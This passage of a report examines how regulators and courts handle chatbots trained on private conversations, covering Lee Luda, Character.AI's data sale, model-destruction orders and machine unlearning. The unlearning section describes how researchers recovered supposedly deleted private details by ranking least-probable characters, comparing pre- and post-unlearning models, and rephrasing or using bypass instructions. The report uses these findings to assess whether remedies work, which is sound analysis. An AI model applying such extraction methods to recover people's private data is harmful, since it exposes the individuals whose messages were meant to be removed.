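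The finding about expectations is also debatable, since the authority found in the same decision that the company had not been transparent enough. Presumably the authority thought most people would guess that a chatbot company learns from its chats. That is plausible for a user in 2026, but less so for someone who joined several years earlier.

### Which app was it?

The authority did not name the app, but the best candidate is Chai, a companion app from the Californian company Chai Research. Dewitte and De Ketelaere (2023), in *Complaint against Chai Research Corp*, asked the same authority to investigate it in April 2023. Chai also lets people create their own chatbots, and the complaint likewise disputed the legal ground for using their data. According to act legal, the authority persuaded an unnamed US company with a conversational app to change its privacy practices and appoint a permanent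 representative in the EU, where Chai Research had no relevant office when the complaint was filed.

These details fit Chai, but the authority hasn't confirmed that Chai was the app, and another app could match the description. If it was Chai, the complainants waited more than three and a half years for a decision.

Their complaint is still useful because it describes how such an app handles a conversation. A Chai user gives a bot a name, a welcome message, a "memory" of lasting facts and a prompt that sets the scene. The app then seems to send all of these to a language model with each new message, so a bot can use a lot of information about its user without any training.

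At the time, the model was GPT-J, which the research group EleutherAI had trained on a large public collection of text that included the Enron emails. So before Chai users began writing to it, the model had learned from private messages between people who didn't know about it.

Dewitte and De Ketelaere also found that Chai's privacy policy did not mention the content of conversations. Dewitte's essay *The risks of AI companion chatbots* quotes one of the company's founders admitting on Reddit that the team had "not thought about" privacy. The complainants chose Chai over its competitors partly because it rewarded outside developers for bots that kept people talking, not for safe ones.

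### Italy and Replika

Much earlier, in February 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing the data of users in Italy, citing the risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. As Dewitte summarises the order, Replika had no proper age check, gave users too little information, and had an uncertain legal ground for using their data. Replika's sexual conversations were a large part of the concern about children.

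In April 2025, the Garante fined Luka €5 million. It found that, at the time of the block, Luka had not identified the legal ground for its different uses of users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy, and had no way of checking ages even though it claimed to exclude minors. It also found that the age check Luka introduced later was still deficient.

The Garante fined Luka for failing to name a proper legal ground, but did not decide whether Luka could have had one for training on users' conversations. It opened a separate inquiry into that training, asking Luka what data it had used for its language model, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymised or pseudonymised any of the data. The Garante does not appear to have announced a result.

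A company can fix the failure that Italy punished by identifying its legal ground and explaining it to users. If Luka did this and relied on legitimate interest, it could train on ordinary conversations under the Belgian reasoning. But few conversations on an app that sells romantic relationships can be free of sensitive data.

### Character.AI's stored chats

Character.AI, an American platform where people talk to invented characters, raises a different problem because its users' chats may outlast the company. People talk to the same characters for weeks or months, and the company stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

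In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI, Snap and Character.AI's owner, to explain how they run their companion chatbots. The commission was mainly concerned with the effects on children and teenagers, but it also asked how the companies use and share personal information from conversations. It was using its power to conduct studies, so the order did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

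Character.AI's owner filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Two days later, a group of state attorneys general told the court that any sale of the business or its user data had to address child safety and privacy (Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026). At that stage they only reserved the right to object.

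According to Belfiore (2026), in *Si un chatbot fait faillite, que deviennent vos données ?*, the company then put the data of 21 million American accounts up for sale for $10 million, or less than 50 cents per account. The data included conversations, IP addresses and locations.

Character.AI was due to auction the chats of 2.1 million minors on 1 December, Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The only bidder the company had disclosed had existed for one day when it was picked. Bell (2026) reported in *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI from auctioning off users' chat* that officials said the sale would include explicit conversations with children.

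By then, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed the sale. Giella notes in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* that Character.AI had stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its bots in 2025. However, the company evidently kept their earlier conversations.

The attorneys general also say that the company had promised users it would never sell their data. US bankruptcy law gives such promises some protection. If a company's privacy policy forbids passing personal information to outsiders, the company can sell that information only if a court approves the sale after a privacy ombudsman is appointed. The court can't approve it if someone shows that the sale would break another law. On 2 December, Belfiore still described the sale as contested.

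A user who expects Character.AI to learn from their chats has no reason to expect an unknown buyer to use them for training, advertising or anything else. Phillips, in *The Ticker Tape*, compares the case with 23andMe, a DNA-testing company that also collected intimate data and then went bankrupt. Customers of both companies had chosen whom to trust with their secrets, but a bankruptcy sale could give those secrets to someone else.

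### Training defaults and human readers

People tell general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about their health and relationships, just as they do companion chatbots. A setting usually determines whether those conversations become training data.

OpenAI relies on legitimate interest as its legal basis for training and lets users opt out, according to Chiara's (2025) account of Italy's case against ChatGPT. KI-Wissensraum (2026), an unsigned website, reported in May that every large American provider trained on chats unless the user opted out. This is weak evidence, and according to the site, defaults change monthly.

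It also seems to conflict with a statement by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, that people review chats only if users have switched the setting on. Both accounts could be true, because when Anthropic introduced the choice in 2025, it showed existing users a window with the switch already on. Someone who clicked "accept" without changing anything could be described as having switched the setting on or as having followed the default.

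The difference matters in EU law, where a pre-ticked box does not count as consent. A company with such a setting can still argue that it has a legitimate interest and that users can object. By the Belgian authority's reasoning, this would be enough for ordinary chats but not for health questions, such as one about a lump or a panic attack. The decision binds only one company, but if other regulators adopt its reasoning, any company that trains an assistant on European users' chats by default will have to find the sensitive ones or ask for explicit consent.

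Dewitte has a more basic objection to opt-outs. They apply to a user's new conversations but do nothing about the data the company already used to build the model.

People may also read the chats. In September 2026, the news site 404 Media reported that OpenAI was paying hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies, under the codename Project Lily. According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI hides usernames and first uses a filter to remove personal information, but the contractors sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. This summary may include earlier uses of the chatbot and roughly where the person lives. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the filter can miss unusual identifiers.

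A contractor who reads about a user's job, town and illness may be able to recognise the person even without a name. Unlike memorisation, this risk arises as soon as someone opens the chat, whether or not a model trains on it.

When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it had told users that people read their chats, the company did not answer at first and later pointed to a help page. Google's Gemini displays a notice that people review some saved chats. Anthropic says it removes account identifiers before anyone reads a chat.

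Constantin argues that EU law already required OpenAI to tell its users who would receive their data. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that an organisation must tell people this when it collects their data, even if the recipient won't be able to identify them. The case was about an EU banking agency that had passed coded comments to a consultancy. Applying the ruling to ChatGPT seems reasonable, but that is Constantin's interpretation, and the court did not rule against OpenAI.

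### Ireland and messages between people

According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), several global technology companies had planned to train their models on data, including private messages, obtained through AI agents connected to someone's email or direct messages.

After talks over the preceding weeks, those companies committed not to do such training. The commission told them that it was "a serious intrusion into the private space of users and non-users" and did not comply with the GDPR. The commission promised to check that they keep their commitments and to take further action if necessary.

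The commission did not name the companies, and neither does Telecompaper's *Irish privacy watchdog secures big tech pledge to not train AI*. The commission supervises many of the largest American companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland, but that isn't enough to identify which ones had made such plans.

The commitments cover training, so an agent may still read a message to answer it. The commission raised concerns about that access because the people writing to the user probably don't know about the agent. It also said companies may use special category data for training only if they fully comply with the GDPR. Several companies have committed not to use it, and talks continue.

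This was a statement about negotiations, not a formal decision. The commission imposed no fine and did not publish its legal reasoning, and a company could still contest the conclusion in a real case. The commission's position is still unusually firm, because it did not suggest that a clearer notice or a better opt-out would make the training lawful.

In January 2025, a LinkedIn subscriber sued the company in California, alleging that it had shared customers' private messages with other companies to train AI. LinkedIn denied it, and the subscriber dropped the case nine days later, after the company gave the subscriber's lawyers evidence that it had not trained AI on private messages. No court ruled on the claim. The case is better evidence that LinkedIn's privacy terms were unclear than that the company misused messages.

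### Can one person consent for another?

Suppose Hana connects an agent to her messages and agrees to everything, including training. Her consent still does not cover Tom, because the GDPR defines consent as a person's agreement to the processing of data about them. Parents can consent for young children, but no similar rule lets people consent for partners, friends or colleagues.

Hana may still show Tom's message to a friend, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal activities. That exemption does not cover the company that provides the agent, so the company needs its own legal ground for using Tom's words.

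A Belgian workplace case illustrates how little one participant's permission counts when a message is shared outside its original setting. A student worker resigned over WhatsApp, and her supervisor posted screenshots of their private messages, with her full name, in a group chat with colleagues. She had not agreed to this and found out from someone else. The Belgian data protection authority (Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit) dealt with the case in *Beslissing 10/2026 van 27 januari 2026* (2026), which the law firm Claeys & Engels summarises. The employer accepted that the supervisor had acted unlawfully.

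The supervisor was one of the two people in that conversation and had every right to read it, but not to decide who else could read the student's messages. Training a chatbot on messages is a less direct disclosure, since the model may never repeat them, but it also uses them for a purpose their writer did not choose.

Without consent, the company would have to rely on legitimate interest. Tom might expect Hana to let software help her answer his message, but he probably wouldn't expect her to let an AI company use it to build a product. The opt-out doesn't help him either, because the setting is in Hana's account.

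The company would normally also have to tell Tom within a month that it has his data. The GDPR makes an exception if telling him is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A company that scrapes the web can often rely on that exception, but an agent connected to Hana's email has Tom's address, so writing to him would be easy. However, notifying Tom and everyone else who had ever written to Hana would reveal to them that she uses the agent.

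One solution is to ask both people for consent. A relationship app could send the user's partner a link and discard the chat unless the partner agrees. This might be practical for a couple, but it wouldn't work for an inbox with messages from 2,000 people.

Another option is to keep only Hana's half of the conversation. But she may have written, "Is your back any better?", which tells the company about Tom's health even if it keeps none of his messages. Brown and colleagues described this problem with their example of Alice's divorce.

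In Luda's case, South Korea's regulator and court found that even the people who uploaded the chats had not consented, so they did not have to resolve any of this.

### How the Belgian and Irish positions fit together

The Irish regulator knows the legitimate interest test well, as it requested the EDPB's opinion on how the test applies to AI models. Its position is stricter than the Belgian authority's mainly because it was dealing with different messages.

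| | Chats with a bot (Belgium) | Messages reached through an agent (Ireland) |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text | The user and the bot | The user and other people |
| What the writers can expect | The company may learn from the chat | The recipient will read the message |
| Who can object in the settings | The person who wrote to the bot | Only the person with the agent |
| Training on ordinary data | Allowed on the ground of legitimate interest | Not allowed |
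| Training on special category data | Only with the user's explicit consent | Not allowed |

In the same statement, the Irish commission reminded people of their right to opt out of AI training, which supports this reading. That advice would make little sense if the commission thought all training on personal data needed consent.

The distinction works well when Hana talks to a chatbot about herself, but less well when she talks about Tom. She might tell a companion bot about their arguments every evening, or copy his messages into an assistant and ask what he meant. The copied messages would then be part of a conversation with a bot, and the Belgian reasoning would seem to allow training on them if their content was ordinary. But Tom's expectations would be the same as if an agent had taken the messages from her inbox.

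Neither authority's announcement dealt with messages that users paste into a chatbot by hand. Science of Love collected its chats in much the same way. It would be odd if a company could avoid the Irish objection by collecting messages like this. A cautious developer would leave pasted messages out of training, although software would have to recognise them first.

### Separating ordinary from sensitive data

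A company can follow the Belgian order only if it can tell which parts of its conversations are sensitive. Sometimes this is easy. If Hana tells a bot that her migraine tablets make her sleepy, a filter can search for words about illness and medicine.

But suppose she had written "Didn't go in today" the day before, and "Same as last Tuesday" a week earlier. Neither message mentions health, but once we know about the tablets, both seem to refer to days when she was ill. A filter that deletes only the message about the tablets would leave the record of her absences. To delete everything connected with her migraines, it would have to interpret each message in the context of the whole conversation.

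Romantic chats are harder still, because who is talking to whom may itself be sensitive. In 2022, the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian law that required officials to disclose their partners' names online. It held that the names were special category data because readers could infer someone's sexual orientation from them. On that reasoning, a man who chooses a boyfriend as his companion character reveals something sensitive before he types anything, and even his messages about what to cook for dinner are part of that relationship.

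A company might prefer to discard every conversation that contains something sensitive. The trouble is that long conversations nearly always will. Suppose that only 2% of messages are sensitive and that they occur at random. The chance that a conversation of 200 messages contains at least one is

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%.

Sensitive messages probably cluster in certain conversations, so the real share would be lower. But people use companion apps to talk about their feelings and relationships, so 2% may be too low for those apps. Discarding whole conversations would leave mostly short ones, which are the least useful for teaching a bot to sustain a relationship.

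If the company filters individual messages instead, it will miss some sensitive ones. If 2% of ten million messages are sensitive, a filter that catches 95% of those leaves 10,000 sensitive messages in the training data. The 2023 judgment on mixed data makes even a few missed messages risky.

According to de lege data's *LG Köln zu KI-Chatbot* (2026), a court in Cologne held in a case about an AI chatbot that the stricter rules also apply to sensitive data that someone provides without being asked. A company therefore can't avoid those rules by never asking about health or sex. Much of what people tell a companion chatbot is sensitive data of this kind.

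EU legislators may loosen these rules. The proposed changes to the GDPR include new provisions on using special category data to train AI. Experts consulted by the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal, 2026) objected that these provisions go beyond the technical corrections that the EU intends this kind of law to make.

For now, the simplest course for the company in the Belgian case may be to ask users for explicit consent and train only on the conversations of those who give it. It would have to ask plainly, for example, "May we use what you tell your chatbot about your health and sex life to train our AI?" Many users would presumably refuse. Those who agreed would be agreeing only for themselves, so their consent wouldn't cover what they say about other people, such as a user's complaint that her boyfriend has stopped taking his antidepressants.

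## Did fines, compensation and deletion repair the harm?

Authorities have responded to the misuse of personal data with fines, damages, deletion orders, daily penalties and negotiated promises. We can judge each of these remedies by four tests:

1. Did the unlawful use stop?
2. Did the people whose data the company used get back what they had lost, or fair compensation for it?
3. Is the data gone from the model?
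4. Did other companies become less likely to do the same?

A remedy may address only part of the harm. Destroying a chatbot, for example, stops it from repeating Tom's message about the migraine, but doesn't undo the harm to Tom if a stranger has already read it.

### The fine

Scatter Lab suspended Lee Luda under public pressure in January 2021, more than three months before the PIPC decided to fine the company. At most, the decision kept Scatter Lab from using the chats in the same way again.

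The penalty was also small for the number of people involved:

103,300,000 won ÷ 600,000 users ≈ 172 won per user.

That was about 15 US cents, and the users did not receive even this, because fines go to the state.

The figure can be compared with two later fines. In May 2024, the PIPC fined Kakao, which runs KakaoTalk, for leaking the data of about 65,000 users, Yonhap reported. In January 2025, it fined the payment company Kakao Pay for sending customers' data to Alipay in Singapore without their consent (PIPC, 2025).

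| Company | Fine | People affected | Fine per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scatter Lab (2021) | 103.3 million won | 600,000 | 172 won |
| Kakao (2024) | 15.1 billion won | 65,000 | 232,000 won |
| Kakao Pay (2025) | 5.97 billion won | 40 million | 149 won |

The commission clearly doesn't set fines by the number of people affected. If it had fined Scatter Lab at the same rate per person as Kakao, the company would have owed about 139 billion won, which would presumably have bankrupted it.

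The fine's deterrent effect is better judged by comparing it with what the company gained. Luda's response database held about 100 million sentences, so the fine came to roughly one won per sentence, or less than a tenth of a US cent. No developer could pay people to write dialogue at that price. Scatter Lab also lost its product and much of its reputation, which together did it far more damage than the fine. But a developer who expected to avoid a public scandal would have had little to fear from the fine alone.

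Kakao Pay's conduct suggests that the Luda decision had limited influence. The company sent customer data to Alipay every day from June 2019 until May 2024, three years after the PIPC penalised Scatter Lab for using data beyond its original purpose. One company is weak evidence, and Kakao Pay may not have seen a chatbot case as relevant to payments. Companies that changed their plans because of Luda would also be hard to find, since they would have had no reason to announce it.

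Fines have since grown, and PIPC's *What's New* lists a record fine of 624.681 billion won against the online retailer Coupang in 2026. That fine was for data breaches, so a developer can infer little from it about the likely cost of training on messages without consent.

### Compensation

The Seoul court awarded each plaintiff between 100,000 and 400,000 won, about 580 to 2,300 times the fine per user. But only people who sued could receive compensation. According to Kang, about 300 joined the case at the start, or one in 2,000 of the users whose chats Scatter Lab had used. They waited more than four years for a judgment, and because the company appealed, they may not have been paid yet.

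Even if there were 400 plaintiffs and each received the highest award, Scatter Lab would owe only 160 million won. If all 600,000 users had received the lowest award, it would have owed 60 billion won. Damages could deter companies much more than the fine did, but only if many more people claimed them.

Few people claim compensation in other cases either. Han's *Interpark Personal Information Leak Incident* describes a lawsuit against Interpark, a South Korean shopping site. Hackers had stolen the details of more than 10 million members, and 2,400 of them sued. The court awarded each plaintiff 100,000 won, a third of what they had asked for.

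The lowest Luda award was the same as the award for a leak of ordinary account details, although Luda's developer had used people's conversations with their partners. The highest was four times as much.

Whether 400,000 won is fair compensation depends on what happened to the messages. It may be generous for someone whose chats Scatter Lab used only to adjust a scoring model, but it wouldn't cover the cost of moving for a woman whose address reached strangers. Without the company's records, however, a claimant would have trouble showing which had happened to her messages.

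Compensation doesn't remove anything from a model, so a plaintiff could win the full award while the company kept the system it had trained on her messages.

### The promise to discard Luda

On 15 January 2021, Scatter Lab promised to delete Luda's response database and conversation model, but it would delete the original chats only for users who asked. It also promised not to train future conversation models on those users' chats, as Koo reported. The company had offered deletion two days earlier without explaining how to request it, according to Cho.

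Discarding both the database and the model would have removed the messages from Luda completely. Leaving the original chats in place was much less satisfactory. People who had left the apps should not have had to ask for deletion, because the law already required the company to destroy their data. Even if Tom had found out about Hana's upload, he would have had to persuade the company that some of the messages in it were his.

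No public record seems to confirm that Scatter Lab kept the promise, and the PIPC does not seem to have ordered it to. Jo and Park report that the commission imposed corrective measures along with the fine, but neither mentions an order to destroy the model. Min, writing for the IAPP, treats model destruction as a step the commission first took in 2025.

Scatter Lab told the public that it would develop a new database and algorithm "from scratch", The Korea Times reported. The company may have done so, since secretly keeping the old ones would have been a considerable legal risk. But outsiders can't tell whether copies survived in backups or whether engineers reused part of the old model in the rebuilt Luda. Other developers may also still have copies of the AI models that Scatter Lab had published on GitHub.

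The plaintiffs needed the database as evidence, so an independent expert could have kept one sealed copy for the court and certified that the company had destroyed all other copies.

The PIPC now checks whether companies follow its orders. In December 2025, it announced that companies had dealt with 103 of the 108 orders and recommendations due in the first half of that year, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver, Kakao, Meta and Others Complete Improvements* (2025). But the 103 include cases in which a company had only submitted a plan, so companies may have completed fewer.

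### Orders to destroy a model

American regulators were already ordering companies to destroy models, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement, when the PIPC decided the Luda case. *Algorithmic Disgorgement* (2024), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, traces the remedy to the US Federal Trade Commission's 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had illegally collected data from Facebook users. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued that companies should not profit from illegally collected data or from algorithms they had developed with it.

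The Everalbum case became public in January 2021, the same month as the Luda scandal. Everalbum ran Ever, an app for storing photos. According to the FTC, the company had told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they switched it on. It then switched the feature on for everyone outside three US states and the European Union, and did not let them turn it off. It also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, despite promising to delete them.

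Under the settlement, Everalbum had to delete those photos, along with the models and algorithms it had developed from its users' photos and videos. Mintz reports that it had 90 days to destroy the models. In January 2022 the company, by then called Paravision, told the FTC that it had done so. Mintz takes this as evidence that such orders work. It is better evidence than any for Luda, because the company had to report a specific deletion to a regulator, but it is still the company's own account.

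The order also came late. MediaPost's *Everalbum Will Delete Facial Recognition Data To Settle FTC Complaint* notes that the Ever app had already shut down in September 2020 and that the company continued to sell face recognition as Paravision. The settlement required Everalbum to delete models built with its customers' photos, but it let the company stay in the business those photos had helped it enter. The terms the FTC announced included no payment to users.

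In 2022, the FTC used the same remedy against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which ran a weight-loss app for children. The companies had collected children's data without proper parental consent, and had to destroy any algorithms derived from it. Scatter Lab's two apps had also collected children's data without proper parental consent. Under the American approach, that alone might have justified a PIPC order to destroy Luda's model, if the model was trained on the children's chats.

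Mintz lists two later cases, against the education company Edmodo and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. In the Rite Aid case, the FTC objected mainly to what the chain's face recognition system did. It alleged that the system had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters and that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent this. The settlement, announced in December 2023, required Rite Aid to destroy the photos and any models derived from them. A regulator can therefore order deletion because of a system's harmful behaviour as well as a lack of consent.

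More recently, the FTC seems to have become reluctant to order deletion. Commissioner Mark Meador said in March that people see deleting data and algorithms as "the more extreme measures", but added that all options remained open (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). On the same day, the FTC settled with the dating companies OkCupid and Match over allegedly deceptive data practices without requiring payment or deletion.

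Companies may also hope that a later commission will release them from an order. In December 2025, the FTC set aside its 2024 order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, according to Alston & Bird's *FTC Reverses Rytr Consent Order Amid Push for Federal AI Standards*. That case was about fake reviews, not training data. But an order to destroy a model is harder to reverse than a ban, because a later commission can't restore a model that the company has actually destroyed.

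In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, ordered Alipay to destroy a model built with data from Kakao Pay users, to address what it called the "root cause" of the violations. The model predicted whether customers would have enough money to pay for purchases in Apple's App Store. Kakao Pay had sent Alipay the data of all its users, although fewer than 20% of them owned Apple devices.

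Kakao Pay challenged its own fine and corrective order in the Seoul Administrative Court, and lost in June 2026. The court found that customers had agreed to the use of their data for identification and billing, but not for these scores (Sung, 2026, *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*). This supports the PIPC's view that Alipay's model was built on data obtained without consent. The court did not decide whether the order to destroy the model was justified, because the lawsuit was not about that order.

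Of the legal remedies, destroying the model does the most to stop unlawful use and remove the data, as long as the destruction includes every copy and any models that depend on the original. Otherwise, a company ordered to delete a chatbot could first have it write a million sample conversations and train a new chatbot on them. The FTC's wording in the Everalbum case covered models developed "in whole or in part" from the data, which gives a regulator grounds to object to such a replacement.

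### Removing data from a model that stays in use

Destroying a whole model because one person wants a message removed would be disproportionate if the company had lawfully obtained the rest of the training data. Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove the effect of chosen data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *SoK* (2025), a survey of these methods, describes the aim as a model that behaves as if it had never been trained on that data.

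Many methods reverse ordinary training. To make a generative chatbot unlearn Tom's message, an engineer adjusts the model's parameters so that his words become less probable instead of more probable. Since this can damage the rest of the model, the engineer also uses a sample of other messages to preserve its normal behaviour. The procedure tries to maximise

average error on the messages to forget + λ × similarity to the old behaviour on other messages,

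where λ is a number that sets how much weight the second part gets.

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested whether five unlearning methods really remove private details. They invented 400 people, gave each a birth year, blood type, postcode and social insurance number, and trained a model to memorise these. They then applied the methods to some of the details and tried to recover them.

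After one deletion method was applied, the model usually answered questions about the removed postcodes with nonsense, so an ordinary user would have concluded that they were gone. The researchers, who could see the probability the model gave to each possible next character, still recovered up to 97% of the postcodes. They built each answer one character at a time, always adding the least probable letter or digit.

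The trick works because unlearning had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking. A model never trained on a postcode would rank its characters more or less at random, so a consistent last place is almost as revealing as first place. The exposure measure that Carlini and colleagues used for memorised secrets would not detect this, because it gives a secret in last place a score of zero, which makes the secret look perfectly safe.

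The 97% is the best result, not a typical one, and the researchers had advantages that a stranger chatting with a bot would lack. They had full access to the model, knew whose postcode they were looking for, and had made the model memorise every detail. Loose remarks in private chats are also harder to search for than a six-character postcode. But the company has full access too, as does anyone who buys the model or downloads a published copy.

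People can exploit other weaknesses without access to the model's probabilities. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) cites studies in which researchers recovered supposedly forgotten information from models by rephrasing a question, translating it or adding instructions to bypass the model's restrictions. A former partner could try the first two without technical knowledge.

*TRACE* (2026) describes another risk, which comes from keeping a copy of the model from before the unlearning. Companies often keep one to check the result or undo a mistake. The difference between the two versions' parameters hints at what was removed, and by comparing them the researchers reconstructed removed text without knowing anything about it beforehand. If a company has published both versions, people who never suspected that the text existed could look for it.

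Even if unlearning works, a company that keeps the earlier version of the model hasn't deleted the data. But an auditor may need that version to check whether the unlearning changed anything, so a regulator should also require the company to destroy it or hand it over for safekeeping once the check is complete.

Unlearning can still make casual leaks less likely. If Luda's successor started giving out a woman's phone number, the company could use unlearning to suppress the number within hours while it prepared a better solution. But on present evidence, a company that has only used unlearning should not tell her that the model no longer contains her number. Hu and colleagues recovered details with what they describe as simple techniques, so more sophisticated ones would probably recover more.

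### Training again without the messages

The reliable way to remove messages from a model is to delete them from the training data and train a new model on the rest. Hu and colleagues call this full retraining computationally infeasible for large language models, and *TRACE* calls it prohibitively expensive.

A chatbot developer often has a cheaper option. If the company fine-tuned a general language model on private messages, it can go back to the general model and repeat only the fine-tuning, without the messages. This removes everything the chatbot learned from them, unless they were also in the general model's training data, as the Enron emails were for the model that Chai once used.

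Even fine-tuning is too slow to repeat for every request. If 1% of 600,000 users asked for deletion over a year, the company would receive 6,000 requests, or about 16 a day. It could collect them and retrain once a month, but Hana's messages would then remain in the working model for up to a month after she asked. The company would also need to know which messages were hers, which is difficult if it removed the names from its archive and kept no other record of who uploaded what.

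Retraining removes only the messages that the company deletes, so the new model could still learn about Hana's migraine from someone else's chat. But retraining is much easier to check than unlearning. An auditor can inspect the list of training messages and watch the company train the new model. To check unlearning, the auditor would have to prove that no technique could recover a message.

### Promises and daily penalties

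On 4 December 2026, Ireland's regulator announced commitments from companies that had not yet trained on private messages obtained through AI agents. If the companies keep them, nobody will need compensation for such training, and no model will need cleaning. Such prevention can therefore achieve more than any of the remedies in the Luda case, which came after the harm.

It is too early to know whether it will. Because the regulator did not name the companies, their users can't hold them to the promise. Another company that hears about the talks might conclude that it can plan such training and withdraw without a fine if a regulator objects. It might equally conclude that regulators are watching closely and that it should not start.

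The Korean fine was a single sum, whereas the Belgian order charges €1,000 for each day a breach goes uncorrected, starting around mid-March 2027. One uncorrected breach would cost the chatbot company €365,000 over a year and would exceed Scatter Lab's whole penalty in less than three months. The company therefore can't pay once and carry on. It could still decide to keep paying if sensitive conversations were worth more than €1,000 a day to it, which is possible for a successful app.

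Nobody can yet say whether the threat will stop the unlawful training. Even if it does, the announced order may not deal with what the current model has already learned from data about users' health and sex lives. That depends on whether the authority expects the company to retrain the model or only to change how it trains the next one. The order gives users no compensation, although EU law allows them to sue for it separately.

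Inspections would help verify both deletions and promises not to train on private messages. When the PIPC ordered the Chinese AI company DeepSeek in April 2025 to delete data it had unlawfully sent abroad, it also required follow-up audits, according to Min. An auditor may need only one visit to confirm that a company has deleted a set of files. Verifying a promise about training takes longer, because the auditor has to recheck the training data each time the company releases a new model.

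## Which technical safeguards have been shown to work?

Auditors can confirm that a company has kept private messages out of its training data. When a developer trains on such messages, the people who wrote them depend on technical safeguards. Scatter Lab adopted several before it officially relaunched Lee Luda in October 2022, a year and nine months after the shutdown.

### The relaunched Lee Luda

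Kim Jong-yoon told Chae in August 2021 that the company had rewritten the terms of Science of Love and was asking users again for consent to use their conversations. The company also said it had erased all the databases and conversations it had collected for the first Luda. The new data would still come from a relationship app, but its users would have been able to refuse. Kim Jong-yoon did not mention asking people like Tom, whose messages someone else had uploaded.

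The biggest change was that the new Luda generated its replies with a model called Luda Gen1, whereas the first sent stored messages. Lee reports in *Controversial AI 'Iruda' on Discriminatory Remarks... Returns After Receiving Better Training* that Scatter Lab said that the change ruled out replies written by humans and that it had pseudonymised the personal information in the training database.

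Generating replies prevents the most direct kind of leak. But a model can memorise training messages and repeat them, so the company could rule out human-written replies only by comparing each reply with those messages. Lee's report doesn't mention such a check.

Kim Jong-yoon also said that the company was removing identifying details more strictly than the government suggested, but the government's guidance was a weak standard for chat messages. According to the law firm Hwawoo (2024), the PIPC's guideline of April 2022 covered only structured data, such as tables, and the commission did not extend it to unstructured data, such as chat messages, until February 2024.

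To reduce prejudice, three people checked whether each piece of training data was discriminatory. Kim Jong-yoon explained that "I don't like that person" can be harmless or discriminatory depending on the context. The company also introduced penalties for abusive users and a model that detects them.

The outside review is harder to assess because Kim Jong-yoon mentioned regular evaluations by outside experts but did not name the experts, and no evaluation seems to be public. Scatter Lab also published an ethics checklist, which it wrote with a government research institute, academics, lawyers and civic groups. Cha reports in *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'* that the company presented the final draft in August 2022, when the public was already testing the new bot. Oh criticises the checklist for treating the scandal as an engineering problem. The checklist mentions sexual harassment in one vague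 sentence and does not reconsider the young female persona.

The PIPC offers a stricter review, in which it agrees on safeguards with a company before a service launches. In November 2026 it reported on six services that had gone through this review. Its inspections, some of them on site, found that all six had put the safeguards in place and that one had cut how long it kept its main personal data by more than 75%, according to ZDNet Korea. No comparable inspection of the new Luda appears to be public.

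### The company's figures and later incidents

Scatter Lab tested the new Luda for about three weeks in October 2022 and reported that 99.56% of a random sample of replies were safe, against a target of 99%. Lee's report doesn't give the sample size or the company's definition of "safe".

Even if the figure is right, about one in 227 replies was unsafe. Scatter Lab later reported that about 2 million users had held more than one billion conversations with Luda. The company seems to count each exchange as a conversation, since it also reported how many users had more than 300 conversations on their first day. At the rate in the test, a billion replies would include about 4.4 million unsafe ones.

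A random sample also consists mostly of ordinary chat, so it gives little evidence of how the bot responds to people trying to provoke it. The company found that weekly conversation per user was about 40% higher with the new model than with the previous one. It published no comparison of the two models' safety and no figure for leaks of personal details.

No independent test of the relaunched Luda seems to exist. The AI Incident Database's *Scatter Lab* lists only the original scandal, but such databases miss unreported incidents. Still, users of the first Luda posted alarming screenshots within three weeks, so if the new version had regularly given out real addresses, some of its 2 million users would probably have noticed.

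Scatter Lab later had different problems with Zeta, an app it launched in 2024 in which people role-play with invented characters. *This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens* (Moon, 2025) reports that the Korea Herald, in a test, easily drew one character, a shy transfer student, into erotic but not explicit exchanges. Scatter Lab's lawyer, Ha Joo-young, admitted that its filters were not perfect and said no system handling 2.3 billion conversations a month could be flawless.

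In November 2026, Zeta disappeared from Apple's App Store. ZDNet Korea suggested that Apple's stricter review of AI content might be the reason, and Scatter Lab said it was in talks with Apple. Days later, Scatter Lab set up a safety team under Kim Jong-yoon's direct control, Edaily reported.

This shows that a company can fix how its chatbot handles old messages and still have trouble with what the chatbot writes. None of it suggests that Zeta leaks private messages. Zeta also collects a new kind of data. It often shows users two replies, asks them to choose one and trains its model on the choice.

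### What remains after the names are gone

Scatter Lab relied on pseudonymisation in its 2021 defence and again in its 2022 solution. But Tom's mother would recognise his message about the migraine even with the names removed. A stranger couldn't identify anyone from that message alone, but might be able to with the rest of the conversation.

A rough calculation shows why. Seoul has about 9.3 million people. If a chat reveals that the writer is a woman, about 4.65 million remain. Her year of birth might reduce this to 58,000, and her neighbourhood, one of about 425, to 137. If one person in 100 does her kind of work, only one or two people are left. None of these details is a name, and people mention all of them in passing. The calculation assumes that people are spread evenly, which they aren't.

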